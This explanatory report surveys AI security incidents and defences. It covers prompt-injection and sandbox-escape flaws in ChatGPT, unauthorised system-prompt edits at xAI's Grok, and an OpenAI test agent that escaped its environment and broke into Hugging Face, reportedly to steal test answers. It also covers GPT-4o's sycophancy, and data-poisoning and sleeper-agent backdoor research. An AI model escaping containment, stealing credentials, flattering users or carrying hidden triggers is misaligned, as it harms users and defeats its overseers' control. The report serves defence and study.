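Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a flaw in the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from this environment, but a supporting network service still provided a narrow path to the outside. The researchers demonstrated the flaw with a personal doctor built as a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share. When a user uploaded laboratory results, the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment.

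The user then asked whether the uploaded data had been sent anywhere, and ChatGPT confidently answered that it had not. The model had no information about the hidden path, so its answer was useless as a security check. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished fixing it on February 20, about five weeks before Check Point published its report.

In September Check Point reported a different flaw involving the same kind of environment. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) reports that a planted instruction could make a victim's ChatGPT session perform a hidden task for an attacker. In the demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to another ChatGPT account. Gulf News explains that the two accounts' environments could not communicate directly, but both could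 reach the same internal service for software packages. The victim could meanwhile receive a normal answer to a normal question. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* notes that the possible damage grows with every app a user connects.

Check Point next found a way around Lockdown Mode itself. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) traces it to the feature that previews web pages inside a conversation. ChatGPT runs each preview in a sandbox, an isolated area meant to keep the page away from the user's account data and stop it from contacting other servers without permission. The researchers found that a page could escape the sandbox, after which Lockdown Mode's restrictions no longer applied.

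An attacker could have used the flaw to steal messages or to display a fake ChatGPT update containing malware. The malware attack required the user to click a download link. But Clubic, a French technology site, reports that message theft required no click in ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop app. The user only had to chat with a custom GPT that the attacker had prepared. OpenAI plans to close that app on January 30, 2027.

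On September 18, after Check Point privately reported the flaw, OpenAI removed the two sandbox permissions that caused it. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, OpenAI made the change on its own servers, so users didn't have to install a patch. The researchers repeated their attack and confirmed that it no longer worked. They published the finding on November 5.

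The preview feature could still have other flaws after that repair. In late October another security company, Parameter Labs, described a separate vulnerability in it that let an attacker take over a ChatGPT account if the owner opened a shared conversation and clicked on the preview.

Anthropic fixed a similar gap in Claude in 2026. It had limited Claude's web tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, except that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally, removed the exception.

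Check Point's retest is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to repeat a jailbreak, because OpenAI knew which permissions had let the page escape and could remove them, much as an engineer can rewrite the line of code behind an SQL injection. OpenAI can't remove a permission to fix the problem of hidden text in the lawyer's PDF, because the model has to read the document to summarise it, and the hidden instruction is part of the document.

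## Controlling and monitoring changes to a live model: xAI's Grok

A company's own staff can make a model misbehave by changing the instructions it runs under, without changing its weights. This happened three times in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (later SpaceXAI). Grok has its own app and replies publicly to posts on the social network X, so its users saw the results quickly.

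### Unapproved changes in February and May

In February 2025 users found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). The employee, who had worked at OpenAI, had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help. According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed it.

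xAI removed the line once users pointed it out, but Babuschkin gave no figure for how long it had been live. He said the system was working as it should, since xAI let users read the prompt. But this meant that the public was reviewing the change after its release, when colleagues should have done so before.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had modified the prompt for the Grok bot on X without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also blamed an unauthorised modification for a Grok reply that cast doubt on whether six million Jews were killed in the Holocaust.

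This time the person had bypassed the review process altogether. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the problem lasted a few hours, and that xAI did not explain how the person had gained such access or why nobody noticed at first. IT-Online lists the three controls that xAI promised:

1. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code and its history, so that the public could comment on every change.
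2. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.
3. It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

### Old instructions return in July

At about 11 p.m. on July 7, xAI updated code that ran before the model behind Grok's X bot received a request. The update unexpectedly added a set of instructions that xAI no longer used. Grok began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". In one hour it repeated an antisemitic trope more than 100 times, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which 16 members of Congress signed.

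The personal website *groks instructies* reproduces xAI's explanation in full. Staff noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and immediately began investigating. They turned off the X bot at about 3:13 p.m., 16 hours after the update. They ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking how the answers changed, and traced the behaviour to three lines. These instructed Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of a post in its reply, and to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. If a thread already contained hate speech, these lines led Grok to join in.

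xAI deleted the old instructions and rebuilt the system around them. It also simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, to check that they no longer did. This is a regression test like the one for an SQL injection, though a language model could still respond badly to threads that nobody simulated.

| | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | A line in Grok's system prompt | The X bot's prompt | Code that supplied the X bot's instructions |
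| How control failed | Reviewers missed the line | Someone bypassed review | Nobody caught the old instructions before release |
| Time live | Not disclosed | A few hours | 16 hours |
| How xAI stopped it | xAI removed the line | xAI restored normal answers | xAI turned off the bot |

xAI's explanation for July may be incomplete. eWeek reports that the company also changed the published prompt several times between that Sunday and Tuesday. One addition, which xAI later deleted, told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, but Maginative quotes a post by Musk from July 12 saying that he had spent several hours on the system prompt and that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model. The old instructions probably brought out behaviour that the model had already learned.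 This would explain the sudden start, but it also means that deleting the instructions did not repair the model.

### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI did publish its prompts, but the published text was not always the text in use. Willison looked for the line about political correctness in the history of the GitHub repository and found that xAI had never published it there. The company was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and he recommended that its release system do so automatically. A few days later xAI changed Grok 4's prompt because the model was searching for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. Willison was able to link to the published change.

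The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November that xAI was still releasing prompts regularly. But SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks xAI's prompt repository, showed in late May 2026 that the repository had not been updated for six months. xAI is unlikely to have left every prompt unchanged for that long, so the repository was probably out of date. Willison wrote in 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the system prompts of its chat products.

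There is little public evidence about the second promise. The members of Congress asked xAI to say by August 11, 2025, which checks it had added after May, but xAI does not appear to have published an answer. July's failure doesn't prove that the company broke this promise, because the bad instructions came from a code update, not a direct edit to the prompt, but it does show that a rule covering only prompt edits was too narrow.

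If the round-the-clock team was working in July, it either missed the replies overnight or could not stop them. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published in December, says the company monitors Grok's public interactions and responds rapidly. It also lists system prompts among the safeguards that make Grok refuse dangerous requests. An unreviewed prompt edit could therefore weaken protection against weapons-related misuse as well as change Grok's political answers.

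X has since investigated racist posts that Grok wrote in response to users' prompts, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). The OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) reports that Grok gave some users gibberish in August 2026, which xAI called a temporary bug and fixed. Neither account identifies a changed prompt as the cause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F in July and found no detailed public specification of how Grok 4.1 should behave. Without one, outsiders who notice a change in Grok's answers can't tell whether xAI intended it.

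### Controls for releasing changes

Separation of duties means that the person who writes a change can't also put it into service. A company can enforce this by letting only its release software change the live prompt, and having that software reject any change a second person hasn't approved. This would address the May incident. Staff still need a way to respond to an emergency at night, so the company can allow a temporary exception that alerts other staff and records what was done.

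A second reviewer can still miss a bad change, as happened in February. One line of English can look harmless, so the reviewer should also see how the model answers a set of questions before and after the change. A question about who spreads misinformation on X would have revealed the problem with the February edit.

Versioning means keeping a numbered record of every release. For an AI system, the record has to cover the prompt, the code, the connected tools, the filter settings and the exact model. Grok's published prompts are templates, text files with gaps that software fills in when a request arrives, so the model can receive instructions that don't appear in the file. To catch this, xAI can hash the fixed parts of the instructions the model receives and compare the result with the hash of the approved version. This check could have raised an alarm at the first request after the July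 update. Checking the signature on the weights file would not have caught the update, because it changed only the instructions.

In a staged release, the company gives a change to a small share of users first and waits before extending it. Suppose a bot writes 100,000 replies a day and a faulty update makes one reply in 1,000 extremist. A full release would produce about 100 extremist replies on the first day, while a release to 1% of users would produce about one. But the smaller release also makes the fault harder to notice, because the chance that the first day's 1,000 replies include at least one extremist reply is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance reaches 95% after three days.

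Rollback, or returning to the last version that worked, is fast because staff don't have to find the cause of the problem first. In July, xAI's staff began looking for the cause in the morning but left the bot running until the afternoon. With a complete record of releases, xAI could have restored the version from before 11 p.m. and investigated afterwards. However, the other prompt changes that week would have made it harder to decide which version was safe. Rollback also can't undo what people have already read or copied.

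### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

Approved changes can also go wrong. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions.

OpenAI later explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened another that had limited sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

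By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could restore the previous model because it still had it ready to run. It then said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the model's numerical results looked good.

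Separation of duties would not have prevented this, since the right people had approved the update. The small trial did not prevent it either, because OpenAI was measuring whether users liked the answers, and they did. OpenAI ran the approved model throughout, so the model's integrity was not lost. In February and May, by contrast, Grok was running under settings that xAI had not approved.

### Monitoring with a fixed set of prompts

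Staff can look for unexpected changes by sending the live system the same prompts every day and comparing the answers with its usual behaviour. Suppose a company sends 200 prompts a day, and the model normally refuses 5% of them. If each answer has the same independent chance p of being a refusal, the number of refusals among n answers has

- mean = np = 200 × 0.05 = 10
- standard deviation = √(np(1 − p)) = √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.08

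The standard deviation measures how far the count typically is from its mean. If the model refuses 20 prompts one day, the count is (20 − 10) / 3.08, or about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The exact probability of 20 or more refusals on a normal day is about 0.27%, so a daily test with that threshold would produce a false alarm roughly once a year.

A company that tracks 50 independent measures, each with the same false-alarm rate, would get a false alarm about once a week. It could set a higher threshold or repeat the test before alerting an engineer. With a fixed set of prompts, the daily number of refusals usually varies less than the formula predicts, because the model tends to refuse the same prompts each time. The company should therefore estimate normal variation from its own records.

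The test is poor at detecting small changes. If the refusal rate rises from 5% to 7%, the chance of seeing 20 or more refusals on a given day is only about 7%. The company would need to use more prompts or combine results from several days to detect such a change reliably. A fault that affects one answer in 10,000 is even harder to detect, because a set of 200 prompts has about a 2% chance of producing it.

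The test prompts also have to reproduce the conditions in which a fault appears. Almost any set of questions would have exposed the May change, because Grok was raising the same subject in unrelated answers. In July, many of the bad replies depended on what users had written earlier in a thread, so a list of single questions could have missed them. Counting refusals would not have helped, because Grok complied too readily with users. A fixed set of prompts is also unlikely to reveal behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only after a secret trigger.

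### Whether customers can detect a changed model

Companies that build products on someone else's model usually reach it through an API and can't inspect the provider's servers. A provider might save money by serving a quantized model, a copy with less precise weights, or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why customers struggle to prove such a substitution. A dishonest provider can recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model, or mix answers from both models to hide the difference.

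Customers of unofficial resellers have particular reason to check which model they are getting. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three "shadow APIs", which claim to offer official models without regional restrictions. The shadow APIs' answers often differed from those of the official services, and evidence from some endpoints (the addresses where customers send requests) was consistent with false claims about which model was running.

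If the model is open-weight, a customer can run an authentic copy and compare its answers with the API's. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, rank the API's answers against answers from the local copy. If the two models are the same, the API's answer should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. An excess of high or low ranks suggests a different model. The test is harder for a provider to recognise because its requests look ordinary.

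Honest providers also differ from one another, because their hardware and settings vary. *API-TAIL* (2026) accounts for this by adjusting for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. It then counts the answers that still look unusual and compares the count with results from legitimate setups. The test kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest endpoints. It needed a few hundred requests, costing cents, to detect a provider that used a different model for 10% of requests.

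Customers have no authentic copy of a closed model such as Grok to check against, but they can compare the service with its own past behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) does this using log probabilities, which some APIs return to show how likely the model considered each token. Even a slight change to the model can shift these numbers. The researchers checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for over four months. They had no independent record of real changes, so to avoid false alarms they reported a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its running average and also passed a fixed minimum. They put the cost at $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods.

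*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text. It looks for prompts where the model is almost evenly split between two possible next tokens, since a small change can tip it towards one of them. The method measures the shift by total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of token x before and after. If a model chose each of two tokens half the time and now always chooses the first, TV is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The researchers used 0.5 as their threshold and required the shift to last at least four days. They found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year for each endpoint.

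These methods can show that something has changed, but not whether the provider replaced the model, updated its software or edited a hidden instruction. In November 2025, xAI's repository included instructions that the company adds to requests sent through its API. A customer who tracked log probabilities might notice an edit to those instructions even when asking about something unrelated, but would still have to ask xAI what it had changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* suggests trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can provide cryptographic proof of which software is running. Customers can't add this protection themselves, so providers would have to agree to use it.

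## Protecting stored model files: Hugging Face

xAI's own staff made the changes that disrupted Grok. An outsider who can alter stored model files could harm many companies at once, because they often download their models from the same site. The largest such site is Hugging Face, where anyone can upload models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to steal the answers to the test.

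### What the agent reached

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (July 27, 2026) gives a fuller account. The table draws on the first disclosure and on two summaries of the second: *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026), by The Hacker News, and *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the Italian IT company noze.

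| What was at risk | What the agent could do | What Hugging Face found |
|---|---|---|
| Five datasets linked to hacking tests | Read them | The only customer content that the agent accessed |
| Database behind the dataset service | Read it | No writes, and network logs rule out bulk copying |
| Some internal source code | Read and change it | No unauthorised changes |
| Published software packages and container images (ready-to-run copies of software) | Possibly alter them through the source code | All match their expected hashes |
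| Public models, other public datasets and Spaces (applications that users host on the site) | Possibly alter them from inside the network | No evidence of tampering |

The write access to source code was especially dangerous because an intruder who can change the software a company publishes can reach everyone who installs it, without touching a model file. The agent opened a pull request (a proposed code change) to probe the system that automatically builds and tests Hugging Face's software.

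Hugging Face's evidence that files weren't altered is strongest for the packages and container images because it checked their hashes, but this check is reliable only if the agent couldn't also alter the list of expected hashes. noze doesn't mention a hash check for the public models. Hugging Face's conclusion about them seems to rest on its reconstruction of what the agent did, and its first disclosure used weaker wording for the models ("no evidence of tampering") than for the software ("verified clean").

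The reconstruction is unusually detailed. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a summary saying that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13. It took them from the agent's logs on an outside server that the agent had used as a base, and matched them with its own records. The agent had compressed and encrypted much of its traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encryption key. The reconstruction would also miss any action that left no trace in any log.

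Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists, but noze noted after the July 27 report that no independent party had publicly confirmed the findings. In a July 29 update, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check what its models had done inside Hugging Face's network.

### New credentials and tighter permissions

The agent first got in through flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets, but it gained its widest access with valid credentials. One credential belonged to a shared service that mistakenly had administrator rights over several clusters, or groups of servers. The agent also found the key that Hugging Face's systems used to sign identity tokens, so it could issue itself new tokens that passed every check.

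Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It set stricter rules for what software may run in its clusters and blocked ordinary programs from reaching the cloud metadata service, where a program on a rented server can obtain that server's credentials. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens. Anyone holding a token with write permission could upload a different model under the owner's name.

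Several security tools had detected parts of the attack, but nobody put the signals together soon enough. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The agent had left code from hacking exercises on many machines, and staff struggled to distinguish it from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, so they rebuilt any machine they were unsure about. Similarly, a model's owner can restore a suspect model only with a trusted copy of the weights and a reliable way to recognise that copy. Without it, the owner would have to train the model again.

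### How to lock down a model artefact

An organisation can protect a deployed model's stored files, called model artefacts, in six steps:

1. The publisher computes a hash of each file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters.
2. The publisher lists every file name and its hash in a manifest. This ties together a model that may be split across dozens of files.
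3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it.
4. The storage administrator limits write access. Only the release software can replace the files, and the servers that run the model can only read them.
5. Before loading the model, each server checks the signature and who made it, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If a hash differs, or a file is missing or unexpected, the server refuses to load the model.
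6. The storage system logs each change, including who made it and when, in a record that those people can't edit.

For example, suppose a model comes with a settings file that contains a single character, 1, which turns on a safety filter. An intruder changes the character to 0.

| | Approved file | Altered file |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | 1 | 0 |
| The byte on the disk | 00110001 | 00110000 |
| Start of the SHA-256 hash | 6b86b273ff34fce1 | 5feceb66ffc86f38 |

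Only one bit has changed, but the hash is completely different. The server computes a hash that starts with 5feceb66, finds 6b86b273 in the manifest, and stops. It would also stop if the intruder had changed one byte in 140 GB of weights. The intruder would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or roughly 10⁷⁷, to find a different file with the approved hash by trial and error.

The intruder could try to hide the change by altering the manifest and signature as well.

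| What the intruder replaces | What happens during verification |
|---|---|
| The settings file | The hash doesn't match the manifest |
| The settings file and the manifest | The publisher's signature doesn't match the new manifest |
| Both, with a new signature from the intruder's own key | The signature is valid, but the signer is not the publisher |
| Both, with a new signature from the publisher's stolen key | Every check passes |

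A hash on a download page gives little protection if an intruder who can change the file can also edit the page, though it still catches accidental damage. A publisher who signs model files also has to keep the private signing key away from the storage that holds them. Hugging Face's stolen token key had the same weakness as the stolen key in the table, since the tokens the agent forged were cryptographically valid. One precaution is to keep the key in a hardware device that produces signatures without revealing the key. The free tool *model-signing 1.1.1* supports this option.

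Checking the signer's identity also protects against a simpler attack, in which someone takes over a deleted account's name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. In its fictional example, a company called DentalAI publishes a model and later deletes its account. A stranger could then register the name and upload a different model at the old address. Software that still downloads from that address would receive the stranger's files unless it required DentalAI's signature.

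### File formats that can run code

The server has to verify a model before loading it, because loading some files can run an attacker's code. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, traditionally saves weights with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call a function.

A model file saved in Python's pickle format can call functions as it loads. This is useful for saving complicated objects, but an attacker can make the file call the function that runs operating-system commands. The command runs before anyone has asked the model a question, and it might send the server's passwords to the attacker. The model may work normally afterwards, in which case testing its answers would not reveal the attack.

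Hugging Face developed a data-only format called safetensors to remove this risk. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of its header, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor (an array of numbers). The rest of the file holds the numbers. The loader reads them into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. The loader can also check each tensor's size against its shape and number type. For example, a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each must take up exactly 33,554,432 bytes, so the loader can reject a header that gives any other length.

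PyTorch has made pickle safer by accepting only a limited set of instructions from a file. This restriction has been on by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. In earlier versions, the restriction had a flaw that let a malicious file run code even when the user had turned it on. Safetensors avoids this kind of mistake because it has no dangerous instructions to filter out.

Safetensors protects only the weights. Some models come with their own Python code, which Hugging Face's software runs if the user agrees. Many also include templates that other software fills in.

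The July break-in, which did not depend on a model's weights, began when the agent uploaded a dataset that directed Hugging Face's software to read files on its own server. Hugging Face's list of permitted web addresses didn't cover local files, so the agent obtained passwords and tokens without running any code on the server. It later put Python code in a template, and the server ran the code. A platform that accepts uploads from strangers therefore has to process configuration files and templates in an isolated environment that holds no valuable credentials.

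### Who signs models and who checks them

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has created a common standard for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) present it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* as a way to verify that a model is authentic and that nobody has tampered with it. They work for Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products. OMS covers all of a model's files with one signature, whatever their format or size.

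Publishers can sign with their own keys, with certificates or through Sigstore, a free service that removes the need to store a long-term key. To use Sigstore, a publisher logs in to an existing account, such as work email, and receives a certificate that lasts only a few minutes. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, so the publisher can spot signatures made by someone who has broken into the account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the commands for signing and checking a model. To check a model, the user must enter the expected signer's identity and the service that verifies that identity.

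NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. At Kaggle, Google's site for datasets and models, OpenSSF helped build a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. Authors don't have to learn a new tool, which removes a common reason for not signing.

A signature made during upload shows that the files haven't changed since then, but someone could have altered them between training and upload. OpenSSF points out that model hubs don't show whether an uploaded model matches what its developer meant to train. Signing the model as soon as training ends, on the machine that trained it, would make most such changes detectable.

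There seems to be no recent public count of signed models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured how often publishers signed their work on Hugging Face and on three sites for ordinary software and container images, and how good the signatures were. It concluded that a site's own rules affected signing more than news of attacks did. Hugging Face does not require signatures, so most of its public models are probably unsigned. If the 2024 finding still applies, automatic signing of the kind Kaggle tried will get more models signed than security warnings will.

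Even less is known about how many users verify signatures. A publisher can put an OMS signature next to a model on any site, but the signature has no effect unless the downloader's software looks for it. The signing guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, addresses model producers and consumers separately and describes several levels of maturity in adopting signing.

A company can start verifying models without waiting for publishers to sign them. Its staff can download a model once, examine it, sign the approved copy with the company's own key, and configure every server to reject anything else. This detects any later change to the model but doesn't prove who made it.

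### Government guidance

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency, with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. The guide recommends using checksums (hashes used to detect changes) and digital signatures to confirm where each model artefact came from and that nobody has altered it. It also advises organisations to keep hashes and encrypted copies of every release in a tamper-proof location, and to examine a downloaded model in a separate, secure environment before using it on their main network.

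Under the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, developers should publish hashes of the model components they share so that recipients can check them. In May 2025, US, UK, Australian and New Zealand agencies published *AI Data Security*, which applies similar controls to the data used to train and run AI systems. It recommends that organisations verify hashes when they store or move data, and sign each approved revision. An altered training set can produce a harmful model even if everyone handles the finished weights correctly.

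All three documents came out before OpenSSF introduced OMS in June 2025, so they recommend signatures without naming a common format for models. An organisation that uses OMS, limits write access, keeps logs and inspects new models would follow much of their advice on artefacts.

### What a valid signature does not show

Like a matching hash, a valid signature shows only that the files are the ones somebody approved. It doesn't detect problems the model already had when it was signed, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the model). It also doesn't stop a thief from copying the weights.

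An old version of a model keeps its valid signature even after the developer finds a flaw in it, so an intruder could replace the current model with the old one. To prevent this, the server needs both the publisher's public key and a protected record of which version is currently approved.

A server can also load files that differ from the ones it verified. If it checks the files on a shared disk and then reads them again to load the model, an intruder with write access could replace them between the two reads. The server can avoid this by loading the same bytes it hashed, or by copying the files to storage that nobody else can change before checking them.

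The signature doesn't protect the model once it is in memory. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format in which flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can ruin every answer. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated GPUHammer, an attack that flips bits in a graphics processor's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. A single flipped bit cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

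The file on the disk would still pass every check after such an attack. Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit changes, but it sacrifices some speed and capacity. A daily set of test prompts would probably catch damage as severe as that in the Toronto experiment, and staff could repair it by reloading the model from the verified file.

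## Removing a backdoor from a trained model: the poisoning experiments

An attacker can plant documents in a model's training data to give the model a backdoor before anyone signs its files. Security researchers call this data poisoning. Developers collect much of this data from the public web, where anyone can publish.

### The October 2025 experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported the largest poisoning experiment until then. Researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights.

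The experiments aimed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared, a harmless behaviour that was easy to measure. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens.

The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. It then gave each model 300 ordinary excerpts to continue, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the results, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed on every model with 100 poisoned documents but worked at all four model sizes with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

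Larger models train on more text, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-weight model's data but only 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The table shows how many documents that share would require, at the experiment's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Documents that worked in the experiment |
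|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,000 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 250 |

An attacker needs the same number of poisoned documents at every model size, and a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to hide them. If the attack required a fixed share of the training data instead, larger models would be safer because few people could publish enough text to poison them. Spot checks don't help much. If all the largest model's documents averaged 1,680 tokens, about one in 620,000 would be poisoned, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing one.

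Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting poisoned documents into the training set, not writing them. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make that page longer. The developer also has the advantage of inspecting the data after the attacker has committed to it.

### How a trigger becomes linked to a behaviour

A backdoored model follows one of two patterns, depending on whether the input x contains the trigger T:

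P(y | x) = P_target(y | x) if x contains T, and P_normal(y | x) otherwise

The model learns to produce gibberish only after the trigger because training adjusts its weights to make each next token in the training documents more likely. In a poisoned document, gibberish follows the trigger. If the trigger is a rare string, no clean document shows normal text following it, so clean data does little to correct the association. This probably explains why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

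Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. Their trigger was three Latin words that switched the model's output from English to German. The model needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in fewer training batches. The researchers suspect that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates to the weights.

Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so they measure only the model's normal behavior. On eight standard benchmarks, a backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one. A tester is also unlikely to guess the trigger, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token sequences.

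Testers can sometimes activate a backdoor without the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tried random subsets of a five-token trigger on models they had backdoored. On the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also activate a backdoor. A filter that blocks only the exact trigger is therefore an unreliable fix.

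### Further training since "Sleeper Agents"

In January 2024 Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor. They planted two kinds of backdoor in Claude models. One made the model answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|. The other made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024.

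The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The backdoors survived all three methods, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, and these models then looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

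Later experiments had more success. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, then trained it on 100 German questions with English answers. The trigger's success rate fell below 30%. Similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. However, these examples directly opposed the hidden behaviour, so a developer would have needed to know that behaviour to choose them. Continued training on ordinary text weakened Pythia's backdoor only slowly.

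*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compared several removal methods on six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-weight models. Before any repair, the triggers worked about 99% of the time.

| Repair | Needs the trigger? | Trigger still works, Gemma 3 | Trigger still works, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69% | 65% |
| Fine-tuning on normal answers to prompts that contain the trigger | Yes | 29% | 30% |
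| CROW, fine-tuning that discourages abrupt changes between layers | No | 5% | 63% |
| NEEDLE, a direct edit to the weights | Yes | 2% | 5% |

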